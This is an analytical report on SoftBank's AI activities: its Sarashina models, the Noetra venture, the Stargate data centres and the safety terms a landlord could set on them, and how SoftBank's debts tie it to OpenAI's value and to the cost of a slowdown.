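SB Intuitions, SoftBank Corp.'s wholly owned AI developer, makes the Sarashina family of language models. It aims to build AI that people can use safely and agents that make decisions and act autonomously. Yoshihisa Ijiri, formerly its head of research, became president in February 2026, when Hironobu Tamba resigned to take on a larger role at SoftBank Corp. (SB Intuitions, 2026).

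The table lists the main models and their parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The first two rows come from announcements by SB Intuitions (June 2024; November 2024), and the last from SoftBank Corp. (2025). The licences come from two third-party listings, PromptLayer's *sarashina2-8x70b* and labindex.

| Model | Parameters | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Sarashina1 and Sarashina2, June 2024 | 7 to 70 billion | Public |
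| Sarashina2-8x70B, November 2024 | 400 billion (465 billion in PromptLayer's listing) | Public, for non-commercial use |
| Sarashina2.2 | 0.5 to 3 billion | Public, under the permissive MIT licence |
| Sarashina mini, November 2025 | A lightweight model | Businesses connect to it through a paid service |

SoftBank's *Interview with Head of Homegrown Generative AI Development* also mentions a 460-billion-parameter Sarashina model that SoftBank Corp. completed in fiscal 2024. This may be Sarashina2-8x70B or a close relative, since its parameter count is very close to the one PromptLayer gives. Sarashina2-8x70B is a "mixture of experts", which means it contains several specialised sub-networks and uses only some of them for each piece of text, so its total size overstates how much computation goes into an answer.

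The terms on which SB Intuitions releases a model determine which uses it can later refuse. It can cut off a customer of Sarashina mini, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded. A non-commercial licence gives it grounds to sue a business that sells the model's output, but would hardly deter someone planning a cyberattack. The company's only dependable control over a publicly released model is therefore its initial decision to publish it.

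SB Intuitions tests its own models under SoftBank Corp.'s rules. In its 2025 answers to the G7 questionnaire, SoftBank Corp. listed safety evaluations among the information it publishes, but not red-teaming results. It mentioned model cards, the published descriptions of a model's training and limits, only for public models. The commitment may therefore not cover Sarashina mini, the version that businesses pay for.

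The company drew on two published approaches in designing its safety tests. Wang and colleagues collected requests that a model should refuse, while Röttger and colleagues checked whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program. A developer needs both tests because a model that refused everything would pass the first.

In February 2026, SB Intuitions began joint research on safety with the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a Japanese government laboratory. According to NICT (2026), the project combines SB Intuitions' skill in building models with the institute's methods for detecting and suppressing inappropriate outputs. This should help block insults, scams and dangerous instructions in Japanese. Filtering outputs is less useful against an agent that does harm through a series of actions that each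 look harmless.

### How far Sarashina is from the frontier

SB Intuitions reported that Sarashina2-8x70B achieved the best results on several Japanese tests that the company ran itself in 2024. labindex gives a much smaller model, the 3-billion-parameter Sarashina2.2, a score of 3.75 out of 5 on Elyza-tasks-100, a set of Japanese tasks, against 2.99 for Qwen2.5, a Chinese model of the same size. These results show that SB Intuitions is good at making Japanese models, but they don't include a comparison with the strongest models of 2026.

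Training compute gives a rough idea of the distance. For a standard language model, a common approximation is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

If SB Intuitions trained its 70-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens (the pieces of words a model learns from), it used about 8 × 10^23 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model could pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, about twelve times as many. Researchers think OpenAI passed that level with GPT-4 in 2023. This comparison is only a guide to the scale of the gap, because the larger Sarashina models would have taken more compute and a well-trained model can do better than its compute suggests.

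SoftBank Corp.'s own choices support this. It uses Sarashina where knowledge of Japanese or control over data matters. SB Intuitions' *"Sarashina" Utilized to Support Database Expansion for "G-Biz Portal"* (2026) describes one example, a project to expand the database of the Japanese government's portal for businesses. But SoftBank Corp. went to OpenAI to find flaws in critical infrastructure. If Sarashina had been nearly as good, the company would have had strong reasons to prefer it, since no foreign government could take it away.

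### Noetra, the national developer

SoftBank Corp., NEC, Sony and Honda led the founding of Noetra, Japan's largest attempt to close the gap. Each took a stake of more than 10%, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank, Others Set Up New Firm to Develop High-Performance AI* (2026), which reported the company's creation in April. It took the name Noetra later (TechNews, *打造國產 AI 日本政府將金援軟銀「AI 專案」*, 2026). By July it had 44 investors. Tamba, the former president of SB Intuitions, left SoftBank to run it and calls it a "last chance" for Japan (Stan, *Noetra's CEO calls his robot AI startup a 'last chance' for Japan*, 2026).

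Noetra mainly wants to build "physical AI", which controls robots and other machines. NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026) gives its timetable. In the year to March 2027, Noetra will begin releasing a language model that can reason. It plans a model that handles text, images, video and sound by fiscal 2028, and hopes to have AI that understands space and the physical properties of objects by fiscal 2030. The only available figure for model size is a trillion parameters, from a Nikkei Asia headline in labindex's *SB Intuitions*.

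Noetra's founders want to overtake American and Chinese companies, but their plan is more modest. The company has chosen to specialise in manufacturing because Japan can hardly catch up in the most advanced areas, such as cyberdefence, according to 快科技's *黄仁勋亲临站台 软银索尼本田等44家日企联手搞AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Nikkei report. Japanese factories have decades of manufacturing data that a lab in San Francisco can't easily get.

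Noetra's hardware could still let it train a model with far more computation than Sarashina. Noetra and Nvidia plan to start operating a data centre with about 27,500 Rubin chips in June 2028. If each chip performed 5 × 10^15 useful operations a second, together they could perform about 1.2 × 10^27 in 100 days, or 120 times the EU threshold. But the leading labs will presumably have advanced further by then. If the two-year forecast attributed to Son is right, superintelligence would also arrive around June 2028.

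### Who can stop a Noetra model

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry selected the project on 30 June for up to ¥1 trillion (about $6 billion) in support over five years. The ministry will pay around ¥390 billion in fiscal 2026, according to News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others*. That leaves up to ¥610 billion for later years, which the government could make conditional on safety tests.

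It is uncertain whether the award includes safety terms. Press accounts focus on the money, the chips and Japan's independence from foreign technology. Any safety terms would be in the call for proposals from NEDO, the state agency that runs the programme, or in its agreement with Noetra. Journalists could easily leave such terms out of a short report on a trillion-yen subsidy, so their absence from press accounts is weak evidence that none exist.

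Noetra has committed to opening its models widely to Japanese companies, subject to security rules that include the revised Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026). Japan uses that law partly to control exports of sensitive technology. It can help keep a powerful model away from a hostile state, but it doesn't require a developer to show that people can control the model. Noetra also plans to release its models in stages, depending on its research progress and how the models work in practice. A safety test would fit into that plan, but Noetra has not announced one.

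As the developer, Noetra has the main responsibility for testing. SoftBank Corp. has lent it engineers and, as one of its core investors, could press for tests. SoftBank Corp. probably couldn't stop a release alone, because a shareholder in a Japanese company normally needs more than a third of the votes to block even the most important resolutions, and the only published figure for its stake is "more than 10%". But it could refuse to sell a Noetra model to its own customers.

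### Whether SoftBank is an investor without a frontier lab

SoftBank has no frontier lab, but it does more than invest in AI. Some of its companies have more direct control over AI than SoftBank Group has as a shareholder in OpenAI. SB Intuitions can refuse to release a model, and SB OAI Japan can turn away a customer. SoftBank Group can also stop buying from OpenAI without selling any shares. These powers cover only a small part of frontier risk, because the most dangerous models SoftBank handles are OpenAI's, and OpenAI decides how to train them.

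SoftBank would become a frontier developer in its own right if a company it controlled trained a general-purpose model that matched the best in the world across most intellectual tasks, including scientific research, programming and long unsupervised projects. Excellent Japanese or a trillion parameters wouldn't be enough. SoftBank controls SB Intuitions, but the company's models are far from that level. Noetra may come closer, but its success wouldn't make SoftBank a frontier developer unless SoftBank Corp. also gained control of it.

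SB Intuitions could face the same safety decisions as a frontier lab well before its models catch up, because the knowledge needed to make a known pathogen stays much the same as frontier models improve. A model years behind the best could therefore give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon, which is OpenAI's "High" threshold. SB Intuitions could check for this by giving two groups of novices the same planning task, letting only one group use Sarashina, and having biologists compare the results. If the model made a large difference, SB Intuitions and SoftBank Corp., not OpenAI, would have to decide whether to release it.

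## Stargate and what a data-centre owner can control

SoftBank's companies in Japan can refuse to sell a model, but OpenAI trains its models mostly in American data centres that belong to other companies. SoftBank Group is becoming one of those owners. Its subsidiary SB Energy is building two data centres in Texas and has agreed to build a much larger one in Ohio, with OpenAI as the tenant. OpenAI can ignore a shareholder's opinion, but it needs buildings, electricity and chips to train a frontier model. How much SoftBank could control as an owner depends on which of these it supplies and on what the leases allow.

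### How Stargate changed

SoftBank, OpenAI, the software company Oracle and MGX launched Stargate at the White House on 21 January 2025. SoftBank Group's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in American data centres for OpenAI, including $100 billion immediately. Son was its chairman. SoftBank was responsible for financing and OpenAI for operations, which presumably included decisions about safety.

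The joint company seems to have done little. More than a year later it had no staff and was not developing any data centres, according to The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*, citing three people who spoke to The Information. Tom's Hardware, summarising the Financial Times, reports that the partners could not agree on who would ultimately control the data centres. OpenAI turned to separate deals with Oracle and others, and now calls Stargate an "umbrella" for its compute strategy, so the name no longer indicates who owns or runs a site.

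Construction went ahead under the separate deals. By September 2025 the partners had planned nearly 7 gigawatts (GW) of capacity and over $400 billion of investment, according to SoftBank Group's *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate* (2025). One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Oracle was developing new sites in Shackelford County in Texas, Doña Ana County in New Mexico and an unnamed part of the Midwest. SoftBank and OpenAI were to develop sites in Lordstown, Ohio, and Milam County, Texas, which could together reach 1.5 GW within 18 months.

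The flagship campus in Abilene, Texas, was running by then, and OpenAI had begun training models there. Fortune (2026) reported that by March 2026 Crusoe, the campus's developer, had completed two buildings and expected to finish six more by the end of the year. OpenAI and Oracle dropped a further expansion that month after long negotiations over financing and OpenAI's changing needs, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026).

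### Financier, builder, landlord and cloud operator

Stargate involves four different jobs, which press accounts often blur by saying that SoftBank is "building" it. A financier puts up money. A builder designs and constructs the data centre. A landlord owns the finished building and rents it out, usually with electricity and cooling. A cloud operator runs the computers inside, sells computing time on them, and is the only one of the four that routinely deals with what the computers are doing.

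| Site | SoftBank's role | Who supplies the computers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Disputed; at most a financier | Oracle | Operating, with more buildings to come |
| Milam County, Texas | Financier, builder and landlord | OpenAI, as tenant | Under construction |
| Cosmos, in Austin, Texas | Builder, landlord and tenant | A SoftBank affiliate, as tenant | Under construction |
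| Lordstown, Ohio | Builder | | SoftBank broke ground in 2025 |
| PORTS-Pike, Ohio | Financier, builder and landlord | OpenAI, as tenant | Lease signed, construction not started |
| France | Developer | | 5 GW planned |

SoftBank's role at Abilene is disputed. Fortune calls it an investment partner, while the technology blog Where's Your Ed At says SoftBank was never involved and quotes a press report that OpenAI was using the site without the company. Neither account describes SoftBank as controlling the computers, which run on Oracle's cloud.

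At Milam County, SoftBank has three of the four roles. SoftBank Group and OpenAI each put $500 million into SB Energy in January 2026, and OpenAI chose SB Energy to build and operate a 1.2 GW site there (OpenAI, 2026). The partnership uses OpenAI's data-centre design, according to Morrison Foerster (2026), SoftBank's law firm. SB Energy's stock-market filing of 19 November lists only 753 megawatts (MW) of computing capacity at Milam County, as summarised in Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026). The January figure of 1.2 GW probably measured total power or included later phases.

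Cosmos is small, at 50 MW, but SoftBank has more control there. The prospectus text in Renaissance Capital's *SB Energy* names SoftBank as the customer, although SiliconANGLE counts Cosmos among OpenAI's sites. A SoftBank affiliate has a 15-year lease and will pay about $2.5 billion in rent, according to Four Points News' *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center* (2026). The lease is "triple-net" (Milbank, 2026), so the tenant also pays taxes, insurance and maintenance. If the affiliate sells computing time to others, SoftBank will be a cloud operator at Cosmos and will be able to see much more of its customers' work there than in Ohio.

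SB Energy's filing covers only Cosmos, Milam County and PORTS-Pike. Any data centre at Lordstown or in France must therefore belong to another SoftBank company or still lack a signed customer.

### The Ohio campus

The PORTS-Pike Technology Campus is planned for private and federal land around a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would take about 8 GW there. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data centre and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) reports a 10-year lease, but OpenAI and SB Energy's lawyers both say 20. OpenAI wants the capacity partly for "frontier training", so some of its most dangerous models could one day be trained in a building that SoftBank owns.

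Earlier reports and SB Energy's notice to the federal Permitting Council put the campus at 10 GW. That figure includes more than IT power, the electricity available to the computers. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026) describes a 10 GW data centre in which OpenAI is the customer for 8 "IT-GW". The remaining 2 GW would cover cooling, electrical losses and spare capacity. That is 0.25 watts for each watt of computing, which is plausible for a site that has to stay cool in a hot summer.

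The largest AI data centre operating in September 2026 was Elon Musk's Colossus 2, with an estimated 946 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. PORTS-Pike would be about eight and a half times as large, but OpenAI expects only 800 MW in 2028, and construction would continue until 2032. SB Energy has never run a data centre. According to the company's filing, all it had in operation in June was about 2.2 GW of solar power and batteries (Latitude Media, 2026).

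SB Energy will supply the less revealing part of the campus, up to the racks, and customers will bring the servers and chips. The costs give a rough idea of the split. SB Energy expects to spend $173 billion on all its data centres over about six years, whereas the Ohio campus alone could cost at least $500 billion including chips, according to Washinmura's *OpenAI in Talks to Lease Giant Ohio Data Center* (2026), a repost of reporting by The Information. The repost also says that OpenAI would control the equipment, so when SB Energy says it will "operate" the data centre, it probably means the building's power and cooling.

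According to Latitude Media, the US government would own a 9.2 GW gas plant planned next to the campus, which a different SoftBank affiliate is developing. SB Energy warned in its filing that nobody had yet financed, contracted or built the plant. Whoever runs it could stop most of the computing in Ohio by switching it off, but would know even less than SB Energy about what the computers were doing.

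On 10 November, SoftBank Group reported a loss of ¥597.2 billion ($3.73 billion) after changing its plans to buy power-generation equipment for American AI data centres. Of that, ¥457.0 billion was advance payments it could not get back, and the other ¥140.2 billion came from changing and settling contracts, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Books $3.73 Billion Loss on U.S. Power Generation Equipment* (2026). Goto said the company had rushed to secure equipment in short supply, according to Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026). Buying early can save years of waiting for a turbine, but it also leaves a developer badly in need of a tenant and so in a weak position to ask that tenant for safety terms.

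### What an owner could ask for

Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that companies renting out computing power could help governments oversee frontier AI, much as banks check their customers and report suspicious transactions. They proposed that compute providers secure models and infrastructure, keep records for regulators, verify what customers say about their work, and in some cases enforce rules by cutting off service. Compute suits oversight because frontier training needs a huge number of chips, which are easier to find and count than ideas or data. They also noted that providers already collect useful information for billing and could learn a good deal without reading a customer's code.

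Heim and colleagues wanted governments to impose these duties by law, but a lease could include similar safety conditions. This table compares what a cloud operator and a landlord could do with them.

| Term | Cloud operator | Landlord |
|---|---|---|
| Security for model weights | Can protect the computers and the building | Can protect the building |
| Reports of very large training runs | Can check them against its records of chip use | Can check them only roughly, against electricity use |
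| Inspection | Can show an inspector the machines and their logs | Can let an inspector in, but needs the tenant's help with the machines |
| Suspension for breach | Can stop one job or one account | Can cut power to a building, if the lease permits |

A model's weights are its parameters, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the lab's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways to attack them. Some involve getting into the building or bribing someone who works there, so the data-centre owner's guards, locks and staff checks matter. But the owner can't control most theft over a network.

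The American government has already tried reporting rules and a form of lease condition. President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations, and owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and computing power. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day before he hosted the launch of Stargate. A week before the launch, Biden had signed a separate order on AI data centres on federal land. Developers leasing the land would have had to meet security standards that covered model weights, and to help evaluate the national-security risks of models developed there. Trump revoked that order in July 2025. It might otherwise have applied to the part of PORTS-Pike on federal land, and it is a useful precedent because it made addressing frontier risk a condition of a lease.

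### Why a landlord sees less

A cloud operator such as Oracle can usually tell how many chips a customer is using, for how long, and how much data is moving between them. Thousands of chips working together for weeks suggest a large training run. SB Energy will see electricity use, cooling, deliveries and who enters the site.

Electricity does at least set a ceiling on how much computing a tenant can do:

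maximum operations = energy used × operations per unit of energy

If a chip and its share of the other equipment draw 2.5 kilowatts and perform 5 × 10^15 useful operations a second, they perform 2 × 10^12 operations per joule. The first 800 MW in Ohio would use about 6.9 × 10^13 joules a day, enough for 1.4 × 10^26 operations. OpenAI could pass Biden's old reporting threshold in less than a day. SB Energy could not tell from total electricity use whether the chips had trained one huge model, trained a hundred small ones, or answered questions from ChatGPT users.

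The pattern of electricity use is more informative. In a large training run, the chips compute and then exchange results in step, so a whole building's power draw can rise and fall within seconds. A landlord with good meters might recognise this pattern. But the swings can damage grid equipment, so labs have an innocent reason to smooth them out, and doing so would also remove the landlord's clue.

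The Hugging Face break-in would have been hard for any outside monitor to detect, because it would have had little effect on the data centre's electricity use. A cloud operator might have noticed unusual traffic leaving the site, but even OpenAI, with full access to its own machines, was slow to trace the attack to its models.

A cloud operator can also see only part of what its customers do. Customers can encrypt their data, and the operator can't tell from records of chip use whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Compute is only a rough guide to danger, so measuring it is mainly useful for helping regulators choose which training runs to examine more closely.

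More recently, researchers have looked for ways to check a lab's claims without exposing its secrets. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues considered security features inside AI chips, monitoring devices attached to the chips, and measures that rely on people, such as whistleblower protection. They found that these methods could eventually back one another up, but that much of the technology had yet to be built or properly tested. SB Energy could offer space and access for monitoring devices, but it would need OpenAI's agreement to attach them and probably help from Nvidia, whose AI computing hardware is the only kind the Ohio site will host.

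### The terms the companies have disclosed

None of the published descriptions of SoftBank's data-centre deals with OpenAI contains a safety condition. They mention no duty to report large training runs, no safety inspections, no right to suspend service over frontier risk and no security standard for model weights. In its Ohio announcement, OpenAI promises a yearly public report on local hiring, community investment, water and energy use, but it offers less detail about the models it will train there.

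The leases very likely cover physical security, since OpenAI wants to protect its weights from theft. But those terms would be requirements that OpenAI, as tenant, places on SB Energy, and they wouldn't give SB Energy any say over what OpenAI trains.

If SB Energy had the right, as landlord, to shut down an unsafe training run, it would have to warn its future shareholders, because using that right could interrupt the rent that is meant to pay for the buildings. Press accounts of the prospectus instead emphasise that SB Energy is "substantially dependent on OpenAI". This is fairly good evidence that no such right exists, though the full leases would be more conclusive.

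SB Energy may have some control over its tenant that it hasn't publicized. Commercial leases usually require the tenant to obey the law, so a serious breach of California's rules on frontier AI might also breach the lease. A landlord would probably wait for the state to act first, and even then would be more likely to ask for a remedy than to cut off the electricity.

### After the lease is signed

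A landlord has the most influence before it signs a lease. Afterwards it can enforce only the agreed terms, and it needs the tenant's consent to add new ones. If each part of the Ohio campus has its own 20-year term, the leases will expire between about 2048 and 2052. Son expects superintelligence well before then, so a lease written in 2026 would need a way to update its safety terms, for example by requiring OpenAI to meet whatever standard an independent body recommends at the time.

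Suspension would also be expensive for SB Energy. It expects about $430 billion in revenue from its data-centre contracts, and Ohio accounts for roughly nine-tenths of the capacity. If rent is proportional to capacity and spread evenly over 20 years, the finished campus would earn around $1.6 billion a month. The loss on power equipment equals about ten weeks of that rent. SB Energy also plans to sign service level agreements, under which a landlord typically promises to keep the power on and pays compensation if it fails. Unless the contract made an exception for safety, SB Energy could owe OpenAI money for stopping a dangerous training run.

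OpenAI had a strong bargaining position with SB Energy. It pays nothing for each part of the Ohio campus until that part is ready. SB Energy also gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to acquire shares on set terms, to attract it to Milam County. The warrants were worth $5.5 billion in June 2026, and SB Energy will treat their original cost as a discount on the rent, according to w.media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq*. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of the value of the first 4.25 GW in Ohio (TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion*). The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO* reported that SB Energy's stock-market listing might slip into 2027. The listing would add outside shareholders who bought their shares largely because of the rent OpenAI will pay.

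The landlord has some leverage because sites with electricity are scarce. When OpenAI gave up the Abilene expansion, Meta considered taking the space. A developer with power available in 2028 could plausibly find another tenant for one building, but would struggle to replace a tenant for 8 GW.

OpenAI could also move a training run to another supplier. It already uses Oracle, Microsoft and the cloud company CoreWeave, so if SoftBank set strict terms, it might lose the business without preventing the danger. This is a good reason to prefer rules that apply to every large provider, as Heim and colleagues do. SoftBank's terms would still have some value if they delayed a risky run or forced OpenAI to explain to another supplier why it was moving.

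Giving a landlord full discretion would also carry risks. SB Energy could use safety as a pretext to demand a higher rent, or cut off a building that was serving millions of ordinary users. An independent panel could instead decide whether OpenAI had broken the terms, as a panel does for whether OpenAI has reached AGI under its agreement with Microsoft. The remedy could be limited to halting large training runs while leaving ChatGPT running. That would require monitoring inside the machines, because a landlord can't reliably distinguish the two activities from outside.

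Some negotiations are still open. Nvidia has only an option to guarantee the second half of the Ohio campus. If it declines, OpenAI must find another guarantor, and SoftBank Group could offer to take Nvidia's place in return for safety terms. Pike County is also still negotiating with SB Energy. Its draft of 18 November would exempt up to 17 buildings from property tax for 15 years in exchange for $1.5 billion (Pike County, 2026). The draft shows how much a developer may concede while it still needs approval, although a county is poorly placed to judge frontier risk.

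SoftBank may have more freedom in France if it has not yet signed tenants there. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most advanced models to assess systemic risks and protect the models and the physical infrastructure they run on. SoftBank could write the same duties into its French leases, along with a right to see evidence of compliance. A developer selling its models in Europe would have little reason to object to the duties themselves, since the law would impose them anyway.

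## SoftBank's debts and the cost of a slowdown

SoftBank Group borrowed the money for its three payments to OpenAI in 2026, and it owes its lenders interest and repayment on fixed dates whatever OpenAI does. A slowdown, in which labs deliberately develop more capable models less quickly, could lower the value of SoftBank Group's stake in OpenAI or delay when it can sell some of it. An indebted investor might therefore want a lab to keep developing such models when it ought to stop. How strongly SoftBank Group has that motive depends on how much it owes and what its lenders can demand if OpenAI's value falls.

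### How SoftBank Group financed the stake

SoftBank Group first took out a bridge loan, which is short-term borrowing that a company plans to repay with longer-term loans, bonds or asset sales. SoftBank Group's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) lists five lenders, including JPMorgan Chase and Mizuho Bank, and gives a borrowing limit of $40 billion. The loan required no collateral and was due on 25 March 2027.

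SoftBank Group drew $20 billion between April and June, according to its *Q1 FY2026 Earnings Results* (2026). In the same quarter it paid OpenAI $10 billion and repaid $12 billion of bridge loans from 2025, which had helped pay for OpenAI shares and the chip designer Ampere. It drew another $10 billion on 1 July for the second OpenAI payment. The group announced in *Early Repayment of Bridge Loans* (2026) that it would repay the remaining $25.9 billion on 15 September, six months early.

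Longer borrowing took the bridge loan's place.

| Borrowing in 2026 | Amount | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge loan, March | Up to $40bn; $30bn drawn | No collateral; due in March 2027, repaid early |
| Share-linked loan, August | $10bn | Cash as collateral; more due if OpenAI's shares lose value |
| Bank loan, September | $11.87bn | Two years; about 20 banks |
| High-yield dollar bonds | $10bn to $20bn under consideration in September | Unsecured notes issued in 2026 pay 7.625% to 8.5% |

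Unnamed people gave Bloomberg the figures for the September loan, and Business Standard carried its report as *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026). SoftBank had originally sought $10 billion, and the loan brought the total it had raised from bonds and loans since January to about $37 billion. It used proceeds from foreign-currency bonds for the last OpenAI payment on 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble as AI Sell-Off Puts Focus on $64.6 Billion OpenAI* (2026).

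S&P, the credit-rating agency, rates SoftBank Group BB+, one step below investment grade. Bonds rated below investment grade are called high-yield or "junk" bonds, and they pay more interest because the borrower is more likely to default. In March S&P changed SoftBank's outlook from stable to negative, as The Next Web reported, and it counted OpenAI among the holdings with the weakest credit quality. Insuring $10 million of SoftBank's debt against default cost about $360,000 a year that spring. Analysts estimated that SoftBank would be $32 billion short of what it needed over two years for bond repayments and acquisitions. The company has promised to keep enough cash to cover at least two years of bond repayments.

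Replacing the bridge loan reduced one risk for SoftBank Group. If $25.9 billion had still been due in March 2027, a slowdown in the winter of 2026 could have shut the company out of the bond market just when it needed to borrow. The September loan is not due until about September 2028.

### The loan tied to OpenAI's value

The $10 billion loan of August has the most direct link to OpenAI. SoftBank Group lists it as a "financing agreement using OpenAI shares". According to Singh (2026), in *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?*, the collateral is the borrower's cash account, and the borrower has not formally pledged the shares. But if the OpenAI preferred shares named in the agreement lose enough value, the borrower may have to add cash or repay the loan. Semafor's *Masa Son doubles down on AI bets* (2026) less precisely described the OpenAI stake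 as the collateral.

The following example uses invented numbers to show how such a clause works.

1. The banks lend $10 billion. The agreement names a block of OpenAI shares worth $25 billion, so the loan equals 40% of their value. The contract allows up to 50%.
2. OpenAI sells new shares at half the old price. The block is now worth $12.5 billion, and the loan equals 80% of that.
3. Half of $12.5 billion is $6.25 billion, the most the banks will now lend without cash behind it. The borrower has to put the other $3.75 billion into the account.
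4. If the borrower can't find the cash, or if the shares fall below a second, lower threshold, the banks can demand the whole $10 billion.

The borrower would probably have to find the $3.75 billion at a bad time. Whatever had halved OpenAI's value would probably have hurt Arm too, and SoftBank Group has a separate $20 billion loan facility backed by Arm shares. It might have to sell shares cheaply or borrow at a higher rate. According to Singh, the banks can't directly seize the OpenAI shares after a default, as they could if they held a pledge over them. That makes a forced change in OpenAI's ownership less likely.

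Lenders were nervous because OpenAI's shares have no daily market price. In the spring, SoftBank cut the loan it was seeking from $10 billion to $6 billion. The Next Web (2026) reported in May that sellers of OpenAI shares outnumbered buyers by roughly five to one in some private markets, and that the prices under discussion were mostly below the $852 billion valuation of the last funding round. In July, SoftBank revived the $10 billion version with a proposed guarantee from the parent company. The banks were then considering when OpenAI would list its shares, according to The Next Web, because a listing would give them a market price and make the shares easier to sell.

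A fall in value triggers the clause whatever the cause, so the banks would ask for the same amount of cash whether the fall followed a price war, a safety disaster or a voluntary pause in training.

### Halving the OpenAI stake

SoftBank Group measures its debt by its loan-to-value ratio (LTV), which it aims to keep below 25% in normal times and 35% in extraordinary ones:

LTV = adjusted net debt ÷ value of holdings

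On 30 June 2026, SoftBank had net debt of ¥10.8 trillion and holdings worth ¥83.1 trillion, which gave it a loan-to-value (LTV) ratio of 13.0%. The ratio had fallen from 17.0% three months earlier, even though net debt rose by ¥2.6 trillion, because the holdings gained far more, mainly as Arm's share price rose sharply.

The example below starts from the June figures and adds the OpenAI payments of July and October. It assumes that SoftBank Group borrowed the full $20 billion itself. In its November results, SoftBank Group valued its OpenAI stake at $99.6 billion at the end of September, and the October payment raises that to about $110 billion, or ¥17.8 trillion at June's exchange rate. The last three rows use SoftBank Group's recalculation for 5 August because Arm's shares fell by more than a fifth between 30 June and that date.

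| Case | Net debt | Holdings | LTV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June, as published | ¥10.8tn | ¥83.1tn | 13% |
| With both later OpenAI payments | ¥14.1tn | ¥86.4tn | 16% |
| OpenAI stake then halves | ¥14.1tn | ¥77.5tn | 18% |
| 5 August prices, with both payments | ¥13.9tn | ¥72.2tn | 19% |
| OpenAI stake then halves | ¥13.9tn | ¥63.5tn | 22% |
| Arm's share price halves too | ¥13.9tn | ¥43.5tn | 32% |

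If the OpenAI stake lost half its value, SoftBank Group's loan-to-value ratio would stay within its normal 25% limit in either version. At August prices, the stake would have to become almost worthless to breach that limit. If Arm fell as well, the ratio would be well above the normal limit and not far below the emergency one. A fall in Arm is plausible too, since investors value it partly for the chips that AI data centres will need.

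These figures are rough. They count the whole stake as SoftBank Group's, although Son's company has a share in some of Vision Fund 2's investments. They exclude price changes since then and two acquisitions due in the second half of 2026, which together cost $8.5 billion and would add roughly 1.5 to 2 percentage points to the August rows. However, OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If SoftBank Group valued its stake on that basis, OpenAI would have to lose about two-thirds of its value to reach the halved figure in the table.

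The ratio also understates the group's debts. According to SoftBank Group's *Net Asset Value per Share* (2026), the group subtracts loans backed by Arm and SoftBank Corp. shares, and a similar contract on T-Mobile shares, from both its debt and its holdings. Adding these back for 30 June gives ¥15.5 trillion of debt against ¥87.8 trillion of holdings, an LTV of 17.7%.

The calculation also leaves out Vision Fund 2's own debts, including the share-linked loan. If the fund passed the $10 billion up to its parent, the parent's net debt and the fund's value would each fall by $10 billion. On the June figures, LTV would drop from 13% to about 11%, even though the group had borrowed more. The 25% limit is therefore a weaker restraint than it seems, and SoftBank has acknowledged that it might exceed the limit "temporarily".

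### The September calls for a slowdown

On the weekend of 12 and 13 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called on the industry to slow the development of more capable models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made his call in an essay published on the Saturday. He also asked the American government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that rival labs could discuss safety, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that safety work need not wait for an exemption. He told Fortune that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 while it dealt with safety concerns.

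SoftBank Group's shares fell by as much as 13% in Tokyo on Monday, their steepest drop since 17 July. *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributed a worldwide fall in AI shares that day to the calls for a slowdown, and reported that chip stocks fell the most.

Because of SoftBank Group's debts and OpenAI's delayed listing, some of the fall might have happened even if nobody had proposed slower research. Bloomberg had just reported the $11.87 billion loan, and investors knew that the company was about to repay the bridge loan and was sounding out buyers for up to $20 billion of junk bonds. Altman's decision on the listing also hurt SoftBank Group more than most companies, because without a listing it can't easily sell its OpenAI shares and its lenders have no market price to rely on.

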